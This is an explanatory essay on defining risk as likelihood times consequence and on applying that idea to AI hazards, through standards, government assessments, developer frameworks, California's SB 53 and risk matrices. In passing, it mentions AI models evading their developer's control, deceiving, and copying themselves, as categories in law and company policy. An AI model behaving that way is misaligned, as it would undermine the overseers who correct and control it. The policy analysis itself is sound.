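# Risk as likelihood times consequence, and its limits for AI hazards

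## What does it mean to say that risk is likelihood times consequence?

Risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. People who manage risk usually split it into two parts, how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers, insurers and regulators often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 counts as a risk of $10. The same method is now applied to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments have to compare a chatbot that misquotes a ticket price with a model that gives bad instructions to power grid operators. Most of the difficulty is in working out the two numbers to multiply.

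A hazard is a potential source of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which risk analysts still cite as a standard account, uses the example of the ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the crossing is very risky in a rowboat and hardly risky at all in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the same in both cases, but the liner is a safeguard that lowers the chance of drowning. An AI model that can give a control-room operator a wrong instruction is also a hazard, even if it has never done so.

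Likelihood is how probable or how frequent the harmful event is, and it needs a unit, such as per use, per hour or per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 uses means, on average, about one error a century for a model that an office consults twice a week, but ten errors a day for a model that answers 100,000 questions daily. Consequence, which many documents call "severity", is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. When likelihood is estimated from past experience, it rests on a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a known number of comparable cases. If testers put a million questions to a model and find 100 harmful errors, the base rate is one in 10,000. But the cases have to be comparable, and a model's record on questions from office workers is weak evidence of how it will handle questions from a substation during a storm.

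### One error rate, two very different losses

For a single event, the formula is

expected loss = p × x

where p is the probability of the event and x is the loss if it happens. Take a general-purpose model that errs once in 10,000 uses. In one job, say drafting replies to customers, an error costs the company $100 in refunds. The expected loss is 1/10,000 × $100, or one cent per use. In another job the same model advises the operators of a power grid, and an error can cause an outage that costs $50 million. Now the expected loss is 1/10,000 × $50 million, which is $5,000 per use.

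The formula works best in cases like this because it accounts for both how often a model errs and how much harm its errors can do. The error rate alone would not distinguish the two jobs, and the worst outcome alone would not reflect that one model errs ten times less often than another. The product also explains why an error rate that is acceptable in customer service can be intolerable in critical infrastructure.

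The $5,000 figure assumes that every error causes an outage. In practice, an outage happens only if an operator acts on the bad advice and no second check catches it in time. If only one error in a hundred gets that far, the likelihood of an outage is one in a million per use and the expected loss falls to $50. So p has to be the probability of the harm itself, which depends on the staff and equipment around the model as well as the model's error rate.

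The result also has a unit, which people tend to leave out. *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, uses euros per year, because engineers usually state probability per year and damage in money. If a grid operator consults the model 1,000 times a year, an expected loss of $50 per use becomes $50,000 a year. Both figures are correct, but comparing one hazard's risk per use with another's risk per year is meaningless.

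Most systems can go wrong in more than one way, and then the products add up:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose the engineers at a utility list three things that the model's advice could cause in a year: damaged equipment ($50,000, with a probability of 20%), a local outage ($1 million, 2%) and a regional outage ($50 million, 0.1%). Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year. The regional outage accounts for more than half of that total, although it is the least likely outcome and the one the engineers know least about. If its true probability were 0.5%, the total would be $280,000.

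A common mistake is to use the wrong x in the formula. Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, warned that people often read "severity" as the greatest loss an event could cause, which can make the result far too optimistic or far too pessimistic. Both errors are possible with the utility's figures. Multiplying the worst loss, $50 million, by the 22.1% chance that anything goes wrong gives about $11 million a year, some 140 times too high. Multiplying the worst loss only by its own 0.1% chance leaves out $30,000 a year of ordinary damage.

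### From gamblers' stakes to reactors

The idea behind the formula is about as old as probability theory. Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts with Antoine Arnauld and other residents of the Port-Royal monastery in France, who wrote around 1660 that people should fear a harm in proportion to its probability as well as its gravity. Sellers of insurance and annuities quickly took up the idea. The Dutch government had often lost money by selling life annuities to pay for public works, and probability theory and mortality records eventually provided a sound basis for pricing them. For a death benefit, the minimum premium was the frequency of death at a given age multiplied by the sum the insurer would have to pay.

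The classic statement of this definition comes from the French mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Later writers tend to date it to 1711, when the Royal Society heard his Latin paper on the measurement of chance, but the English sentence they quote is from the 1756 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*, the book that grew out of that paper. De Moivre wrote there that the true measure of the risk of losing a sum is "the product of the Sum adventured multiplied by the Probability of the Loss". In his example, player A stakes £5, player B stakes £3, and A has four chances in six of winning. A's risk is £5 × 2/6, or £1⅔, and A's expectation of winning B's stake is £3 × 4/6, or £2. A's expected net gain is therefore a third of a pound. De Moivre also notes that a person with several expectations on several sums can add them together, which gives the longer formula above.

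A gambler can work out the odds by counting the possible outcomes. An insurer with thousands of policies pays out close to the average every year, so its expected loss is nearly the same as its actual loss. Nuclear engineers could not count the chances of an accident in this way, and they did not have thousands of cases over which losses would average out.

In the 1950s the American Atomic Energy Commission assessed reactor accidents without multiplying likelihood by consequence. According to *A Brief History of Quantitative Risk Assessment*, an article from the think tank Resources for the Future, the commission used the idea of a "maximum credible accident". Plant designers had to cover every accident considered credible, and analysts then studied the hypothetical consequences of those that were not. A 1957 study described three releases of radioactivity from a 200-megawatt plant 30 miles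 from a large population centre, and concluded that nobody knew how improbable they were. Engineers kept improving their designs to make a catastrophic release less probable, but the improvement did not show up in a method that looked only at consequences. Meanwhile the industry was planning reactors of around 1,000 megawatts closer to cities, which would look plainly worse under the same method.

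Probabilistic risk assessment puts numbers on the likelihood of each accident as well as on its consequences. Rechard traces its tools to work in the late 1950s and early 1960s on the reliability of systems that deliver nuclear weapons, while Resources traces them to the aerospace programme of the 1960s. They were first used at full scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study caused such an uproar among scientists that Congress set up an independent panel, which found that it had "greatly understated" its uncertainties, and the commission withdrew it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the method came back into use in a new generation of assessments that corrected some of the defects.

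After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's crewed-flight office began work on numerical safety goals but did not adopt them. The official reason was that managers would not appreciate how uncertain the calculations were. According to Resources, the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger revealed another reason. The first estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure were so high that publishing them would have endangered the whole space programme. NASA has used quantitative risk analysis since then. The episode illustrates how an organisation can reject an estimate of likelihood because it is unwelcome and give its uncertainty as the excuse, though this is little reason to doubt the arithmetic itself.

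### Three questions in place of one product

By this time, risk analysts could not agree on what a risk was. The Society for Risk Analysis, founded in 1980, set up a committee to define the word. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, then gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly.

The definition that has lasted best came from outside the committee, in the first issue of the society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick, consulting engineers experienced with nuclear plants, proposed that asking about a risk means asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. They formally defined a hazard as the same list without the probabilities.

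A list is hard to take in at a glance, so the two engineers turn it into a graph, which many fields now call an exceedance curve. The recipe is short. Sort the scenarios from least to most damaging, making sure that no event appears under two headings. Then start at the bottom of the list and add up the probabilities on the way to the top. Each running total is the probability of a loss at least that large. For the utility's three outcomes it looks like this:

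| Outcome | Probability in the year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged equipment | 0.200 | $50,000 | 0.221 |
| Local outage | 0.020 | $1 million | 0.021 |
| Regional outage | 0.001 | $50 million | 0.001 |

Plotting the last column against the losses gives a staircase that goes down to the right. With more scenarios, the steps shrink and the staircase approaches a smooth curve. The Reactor Safety Study had published curves like this, showing how often air crashes, dam failures and other human-caused accidents kill at least a given number of people.

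Suppose a second utility's model causes a nuisance fault costing $100,000 in eight years out of ten and never causes a larger loss. Its expected loss is 0.8 × $100,000, again $80,000 a year. The formula gives the two utilities the same risk, but their curves are very different. The second utility is far more likely to lose $100,000 in a given year, but only the first can lose $50 million. The second needs a bigger maintenance budget, while the first needs to work out whether it would survive a $50 million loss.

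Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" mainly for this reason. They called the definition misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". For a single scenario, the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which in their words is "clearly not the same thing at all". For many scenarios, the product gives the mean of the curve, which leaves out the shape the reader needs. When two curves cross, as those of the two utilities do, neither risk is simply the larger.

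The product has a further difficulty when damage comes in several kinds, because money and deaths cannot be added together until somebody puts a price on a death. The triplets allow x to hold several quantities at once, which turns the curve into a surface. The paper shows such a surface for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, as a table of the probabilities that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. This matters in practice for AI because the harms that lawmakers have in mind include injuries, financial losses and violations of rights, and no market sets an exchange rate between them.

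Third, the product leaves out how well anyone knows the likelihood. The two engineers separate frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. They define a probability by comparison with drawing from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving a horse a 0.632 chance of winning means being exactly as confident that it will win as that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower. This distinction lets an analyst express uncertainty about a frequency as a probability. For the model with one error in 10,000 uses, testers might have found 100 errors in a million trials, or a single error in 10,000 trials. The observed error rate and the $5,000 per use are the same in both cases, but in the second the true rate could easily be one in 3,000 or one in 50,000. The fuller version of the definition therefore uses a family of curves,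 one for each level of confidence, and the distance between them shows how uncertain the likelihood is.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that any list of scenarios leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category to the list called "other". They said an analyst should estimate its probability from the evidence, like any probability, starting from the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also argued that these omissions cannot count against reactors in particular, since any alternative to reactors has unlisted scenarios too. This second argument seems to overlook differences between technologies. One with a century of accidents behind it leaves less room for surprises than one with a decade, so "other" may deserve a much higher probability for some technologies than for the rest.

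The product is still useful, and Kaplan and Garrick don't claim otherwise. People choosing between options have to compare them, and Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce a curve, or a whole family of curves, to one number by weighting each loss and taking the average. They urge caution because this step involves "a great loss of information". They prefer to compare the curves of two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra cost, because they think no risk is acceptable or unacceptable apart from the benefits that come with it. That works for two designs, but a company with 200 hazards to assess will want something quicker, which is one reason so many companies use a product or a risk matrix (a table that sorts risks into categories of likelihood and consequence). Even the average is hard to estimate when a few extreme events make up most of the losses.

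Specialists have mostly moved towards describing risk by the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, not by a single number. In 1997 Kaplan went further than he had in 1981 and held that risk is only the complete set of triplets, not a number or a curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. Regulators have sometimes taken this approach too. Rechard notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency has required the entire distribution for radioactive waste disposal since 1985. Yet Aven (2012), who surveyed the idea's development in *The risk concept*, found that definitions based on expected values still strongly influenced the field, despite the arguments against them.

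### What the standards and the law mean by risk

Four definitions of risk matter most for AI, and they differ. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and its severity. A note adds that the probability covers exposure to the hazard, the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. (This correction reduced the $5,000 to $50.) Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words, including "combination".

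ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk much more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. The definition mentions likelihood and consequences only in a note on how people usually express risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ISO documents for use with the most capable AI systems. It takes the overall process from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 aims to prevent harm to people. This choice is sensible because, under a definition based on a company's objectives, an injury to a stranger counts only so far as the company has made strangers' safety an objective.

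The AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023 comes closest to multiplication. It defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not prescribe multiplying the two, although a composite measure sounds like a single figure and most readers will think of the product first. For negative impacts, the framework calls risk a "function" of the size of the harm and its likelihood, and a product is only one of many possible functions.

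None of the four texts requires anyone to multiply likelihood by consequence. One hazard might have a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 loss and another a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss, so that both products are $100. A developer who reads "combination" as a product has to rank the two equally, and could argue that a regulator who tolerates the first must tolerate the second. A regulator who reads the word as a pair of facts may accept the first and refuse the second, and the developer could not use the text of the AI Act to call that a mistake in arithmetic. Developers also benefit from this looseness, because two companies can combine the same likelihoods and severities by different rules, reach opposite priorities and both stay within the definition.

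## Who is asked to apply the formula to AI, and do they?

Any rule for combining likelihood and consequence requires an estimate of each. Since 2023 the US government has ordered its agencies to assess AI risks to power, water and other essential services, the EU has drawn up a code for developers of the most capable models, and California has passed a law on AI catastrophes. The resulting documents contain many descriptions of harm but very few estimates of likelihood.

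### Seventeen assessments, one likelihood

The American agencies went first. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave them 90 days to report on how AI could endanger the country's critical infrastructure and required a new report every year after that. Nine agencies, including the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, wrote 17 assessments covering all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) collected them, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinated the work.

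The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then read all 17. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the auditors compared them with six activities that they had drawn from federal guidance on risk assessment:

| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Describing the method | 15 complete, 2 partial |
| Identifying uses of AI in the sector | 17 complete |
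| Identifying risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact) | 16 partial, 1 absent |
| Evaluating the level of risk | None complete |
| Identifying precautions | 16 complete, 1 absent |
| Matching precautions to risks | 7 partial, 10 absent |

Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one gave a likelihood, and none had a measure that reflected both the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of its harm. GAO kept the sectors anonymous because the assessments may be sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether the single likelihood was a number or a word. It may not have been the likelihood of harm, because GAO defined likelihood for this item as the probability that a given threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", and an attacker who could break into a water plant's control system may never try.

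Agencies listed sensible precautions, such as testing models, installing fail-safes and adding kill switches, but most didn't connect them to particular risks. One assessment described the dangers of using AI to run network equipment and mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but named none. GAO thought the missing connections were partly because the agencies had not yet evaluated the level of risk. Without ranking their hazards, agencies have little basis for deciding which precautions to fund first.

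### Did anyone look for the numbers?

The agencies blamed the deadline, the rapid changes in AI and the lack of data on its use in their sectors. CISA officials added that there was little historical data on such a new technology and that this might not change soon. If so, perhaps nobody could have estimated the likelihoods. But most agencies also said they had followed the template that DHS gave them in late 2023, which left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of precautions to risks, the same three things that the assessments lack. On the items that the template did cover (method, uses of AI and precautions), at least 15 of the 17 assessments were complete, despite the same deadline and shortage of data.

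The audit shows that hardly anyone looked for likelihoods, but not whether they would have found any. Some signs suggest it would have been hard. Agencies described impact far more often than likelihood, which makes sense because an electricity company knows from storms and equipment failures how much harm a blackout does, whatever causes it, but the chance that an AI model causes one depends on the model. In August 2024, six months into the audit, DHS also issued a new template that had room for percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. The framework for AI in critical infrastructure that it published in November covered only impact. Either DHS did not know how to ask for likelihoods or it did not expect useful answers.

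The difficulty of estimating likelihood probably varies with the type of event. CISA's guidance sorted AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI. A utility can begin to measure design failures by giving a model 10,000 past control-room situations and counting how often it gives wrong advice. The likelihood of an attack depends on adversaries, who can change their plans when the defences change. A template with a single box for "likelihood" would have mixed a measurable rate with a guess about attackers' intentions.

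The obvious test was to ask agencies explicitly for the numbers and give them more time. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance and promised to do it by 31 March 2025, although the second round of assessments was due in January. By the end of January, the order that required them was no longer in force. A new order in the Federal Register (2025) described it as revoked and required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. In March, another order led DHS to pause the government's wider infrastructure policy for a review, and DHS says agencies can't develop any sector assessments until the review ends. GAO's July 2026 update still lists the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS first promised.

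### What developers promise in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses likelihood more directly. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company that signs promises to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for every systemic risk it identifies, and to do so before it puts the model on the market.

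The estimate comes near the end of a longer process. The developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It also tests the model and then builds a risk model, an account of the steps from the model's capabilities to the harm. This process is close to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions.

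The Code lets developers express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in any other adequate form, using numbers or words. Its examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The pairs are written with a multiplication sign, but "unlikely" can't be multiplied by "high", and "critical" on its own doesn't show the probability or the impact.

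Even the most exact example doesn't specify a time period. If a developer reports a 1–2% chance of €1 billion in damage, the expected loss is €10 million to €20 million, but that could be per year or over the whole time the model is on sale. For a model sold for three years, the two readings differ by a factor of about three.

Some of this looseness is reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI, and that discrimination and other human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly in any form. A single risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, which one score would not distinguish. But they find that developers lack specific guidance on how to present such estimates usefully without hiding the uncertainty. A regulator who receives "moderate" from one company and "3–5%, €100 million" from another can't tell which risk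 is larger.

The estimate may also have little effect on the final decision. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers by what a model can do. They may include risk estimates in these definitions, but only as an option. They must still take the results of their analysis into account and justify their judgement in a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. A developer could therefore sign the Code, base its tiers entirely on whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and report the likelihood of an actual attack as "unlikely".

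### What the companies' own frameworks contain

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI, which has rated AI companies' risk management since 2024. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company stated the risk it would accept as severity multiplied by probability, and none published severity and probability scores for its risk models.

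Some companies specified a consequence but not a likelihood. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A reader of OpenAI's framework can't tell whether the company would accept a 1% chance of severe harm or only one in a million. For a loss of $200 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion at the higher probability and $200,000 at the lower.

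Cohere and NVIDIA came closest to the formula. Cohere graded the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but the third factor means that the result is no longer an expected loss. Neither company appears to have connected its scores to scenarios of how harm would occur. The raters gave Cohere 8% overall, the lowest of the twelve companies, and NVIDIA 16%, which was below the median. They evidently regarded a stated likelihood and severity as a small part of managing a risk, which seems right if nobody can tell where those values come from.

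Cohere's framework also shows how a risk can be left out when its likelihood is unknown. The company excluded the risk of models that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because studies of how likely this is to cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". But leaving a hazard out of the total has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which is a much stronger claim than weak studies can support.

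Likelihoods are missing partly because developers mostly track what their models can do. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Many set their limits with phrases like "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the help a model gives an attacker, without explaining how much help is meaningful. To estimate the likelihood of harm from a dangerous ability, a developer needs to know how many people would try to misuse it and how often the safeguards would stop them. No framework had a measurable target for those safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts that get past them.

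The ratings have limits. The team read only the frameworks, so a company that estimates likelihoods internally, or in its documents on a particular model, would get no credit for doing so. The criteria come from a scheme based on aviation and nuclear power, and the scheme's lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the raters. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. These are good reasons to give little weight to differences of a few percentage points between companies. They matter less for the finding that probabilities are missing, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

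The frameworks have changed since then. The SaferAI team rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The current version has a chapter on Risk Reports, which includes rules for outside review. In the first of these reports, Anthropic set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. This is much closer to the estimate that the EU's Code requires. Any likelihoods would now appear in these reports, which the SaferAI team did not examine. But a company can describe a degree of risk in words, so the new format alone does not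 guarantee a numerical estimate.

### A catastrophe with a size but no probability

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires safety frameworks from large developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the copy that AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition sets no numerical threshold for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

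Legislators lowered the threshold. An early bill analysis by the California State Assembly put it at more than 100 people, and a later one gives the present figure of 50. Both analyses use the phrase "foreseeable and material".

A threshold based only on the size of an incident gives odd results when judged by expected loss. Suppose one model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single incident with $1.1 billion in damage, and another has an even chance each year of causing one with $900 million. The expected loss is $1.1 million a year for the first model and $450 million for the second, but only the first can pose a catastrophic risk under the property threshold. A thousand separate incidents of $10 million each would cost $10 billion but would not qualify because no single incident is large enough.

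Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a numerical limit on probability. After a disaster, investigators can count the injured and add up the damage, but they can't check whether the chance beforehand was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A numerical limit would also tempt developers to produce estimates just below it. Without one, though, two developers can disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance is "material", and both can have reasonable arguments.

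SB 53 also leaves open whether developers apply the formula, because none of the duties described here requires them to estimate a probability. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risk. They must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use internally.

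A company also has little reason to volunteer a numerical risk limit. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in 100,000 a year, for which a regulator can at least ask to see the calculation.

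### Who knows the likelihood and who knows the cost

Even a regulator who insisted on numbers would have trouble finding one company that knew both the likelihood and the consequence of an error. A developer can test a model on a million questions and count the errors, but it may not know that one customer uses the model to draft refund letters and another to advise grid operators. The grid company knows that an outage would cost $50 million, but it has far fewer test results for estimating how often the model makes errors.

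The earlier grid example had an expected loss of $50 per use. If the grid company knows only that the model's error rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, its estimate could be anything from $5 to $500. If the developer knows the error rate but not whether the customer is writing refund letters or running a grid, its estimate could be anything from one cent to $50. The example also assumed that one error in a hundred gets past the staff and equipment. Neither company can work out that figure alone, because it depends on both the operator's checks and how convincing the model's mistakes are.

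Existing rules mostly follow the same division. The EU's Code covers models, not the AI systems that other companies build from them. Signatories consider the software around a model only "as reasonably foreseeable", and the explicit duty to monitor a model inside a larger system applies to systems they provide or deploy themselves. The Code's introductory principles mention information-sharing agreements with downstream companies but don't require them. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to it. It requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, which include injuries from a loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, so the reports won't provide a base rate for ordinary bad advice in a control room.

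The people who wrote the 17 American assessments knew their sectors well but told GAO that they lacked data on how those sectors used AI and what could go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues list linking such data as an open problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised statistics on how people use their models, and voluntary databases collect reports of incidents. But there is no systematic way to connect a model to the products that contain it, the ways people use those products and the harm that follows. Companies may also prefer to keep their information private, because an attacker could use a list of a utility's most expensive weak points and competitors could use a developer's error rates.

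A recent US executive order could let some operators estimate both the likelihood and the consequences of a model's errors themselves. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order focuses on cybersecurity, but a grid operator with early access could also ask the model its own control-room questions and work out the consequences of each wrong answer. At 1,000 questions a day, it would expect about three errors in 30 days if the true rate were one in 10,000, and about 30 if the rate were one in 1,000. It could easily tell those two rates apart, but it could not reliably distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 5,000, although the second rate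 would double its expected loss.

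## Why can a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order?

A company with only a rough idea of likelihood and consequence can still sort its hazards with a risk matrix, which uses words or scores instead of exact figures, so nobody has to defend a probability of 0.1%. The EU's Code accepts a matrix as a way of reporting risks. But a risk in a red cell doesn't always have a larger expected loss than a risk in a yellow cell, though people who use a matrix generally assume it does. For some sets of hazards, every comparison based on the colours is wrong.

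### From two estimates to a colour

Engineers build a risk matrix by dividing likelihood and consequence into bands, typically between three and eight of each, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Each pair of bands forms a cell, and each cell gets a colour, a word or a score. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow that somebody should watch it and reduce it if possible, and red that somebody has to act. Users list what could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and consequence of each event, find its cell, and start with the events in red cells.

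Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examine a matrix from oil drilling with these six bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1% | Up to $100,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $100,000–$250,000 |
| 3 | 5–10% | $250,000–$1 million |
| 4 | 10–20% | $1–5 million |
| 5 | 20–40% | $5–20 million |
| 6 | Over 40% | Over $20 million |

Many companies multiply the likelihood score by the consequence score. The utility's damaged equipment (20%, $50,000) then scores 4 × 1 = 4, the local outage (2%, $1 million) scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the regional outage (0.1%, $50 million) scores 1 × 6 = 6. The two outages tie, although the regional one has two and a half times the expected loss. Even if a regional outage became five times as likely, its score would still be 6. A $50 billion loss, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP, would also fall in the same top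 band as a $21 million loss.

A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called "range compression". This is unavoidable when risks are sorted into categories, and a user who knows about it can allow for it. Rating a smaller risk above a larger one is a worse fault, and Cox looked for the conditions that would prevent it.

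### The colouring that Cox's conditions allow

Suppose likelihood and consequence both run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is their product. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post that goes through the proof, sets out three conditions.

Weak consistency, a minimal requirement for a risk matrix, means that every risk in a red cell has a larger product than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Lines joining points with equal products slope downwards, but the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so such a line would cross the shared edge, leaving some green points above it and some red points below it. For example, suppose a green cell covers consequences up to one third, and the red cell next to it covers consequences from one third to two thirds. A green risk with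 a likelihood of 0.99 and a consequence of 0.32 has a product of about 0.32, while a red risk with a likelihood of 0.70 and a consequence of 0.35 has a product of about 0.25.

A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left-hand column. Every cell there includes points where the likelihood or the consequence is almost zero, so some of its products are smaller than some in the green corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours, including one that separates red from green.

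Under Cox's betweenness condition, a small increase in both likelihood and consequence must not take a risk straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this, because its green and red cells meet at a corner.

Consistent colouring requires risks of equal size to have the same colour. A grid of rectangles can't fully achieve this because the lines of equal risk cut across the cells. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green and lets the middle colour hold a mixture.

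Together the three conditions force the whole left-hand column and the whole bottom row to be green, and they keep red out of the next column and the next row. For a three-colour matrix with equal bands, that leaves one possible colouring if it is three by three and one if it is four by four. This is the smaller of the two, with the range of products that each cell can contain:

| Likelihood | Consequence 0–⅓ | Consequence ⅓–⅔ | Consequence ⅔–1 |
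|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔–1 | Green (0–0.33) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) | Red (0.44–1) |
| ⅓–⅔ | Green (0–0.22) | Yellow (0.11–0.44) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) |
| 0–⅓ | Green (0–0.11) | Green (0–0.22) | Green (0–0.33) |

Red and green no longer overlap, but yellow overlaps both. A yellow risk can be as small as 0.11, a third of the largest green risk, or as large as 0.67, one and a half times the smallest red risk.

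The bottom right-hand cell is green, so if the top of the consequence scale were a thousand deaths, a 30% chance of a thousand deaths would be green. This is arithmetically correct, since its score of 0.3 is lower than any score in the red cell, but safety engineers would not accept it. Most designers colour that corner yellow or red, and then the matrix breaks Cox's rules. Narrower likelihood bands at the low end help, because the bottom row can then stand for a chance of less than one in a million instead of less than one in three.

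### How many comparisons can anyone rely on?

Cox found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A two-by-two matrix shows why the figure is so low. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, with the bottom left-hand cell rated "low", the top right-hand cell "high" and the other two "medium". The product of likelihood and consequence runs from 0 to 0.25 in the low cell, from 0.25 to 1 in the high cell and from 0 to 0.5 in the medium cells. The rating guarantees the right order only when one hazard is high and the other is low. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, that happens for one pair in eight.

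Of the other seven pairs in eight, three are ties, which the user can break only by guessing or by going back to the numbers. The remaining four pair a medium risk with a high or a low one. If the risks are evenly spread, the colours rank about nine in ten of these pairs correctly, but the user can't tell which ones. The share of guaranteed comparisons also depends on the matrix's design. In the four-by-four matrix that follows Cox's rules, it is about 22%, again assuming an even spread. So Cox's "less than 10%" is a fair warning against trusting any particular comparison, but it doesn't mean that 90% of comparisons are wrong.

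All of this depends on likelihood and consequence being unrelated, and among real hazards they rarely are.

### When every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their consequence rises, because its users would make better decisions by choosing at random.

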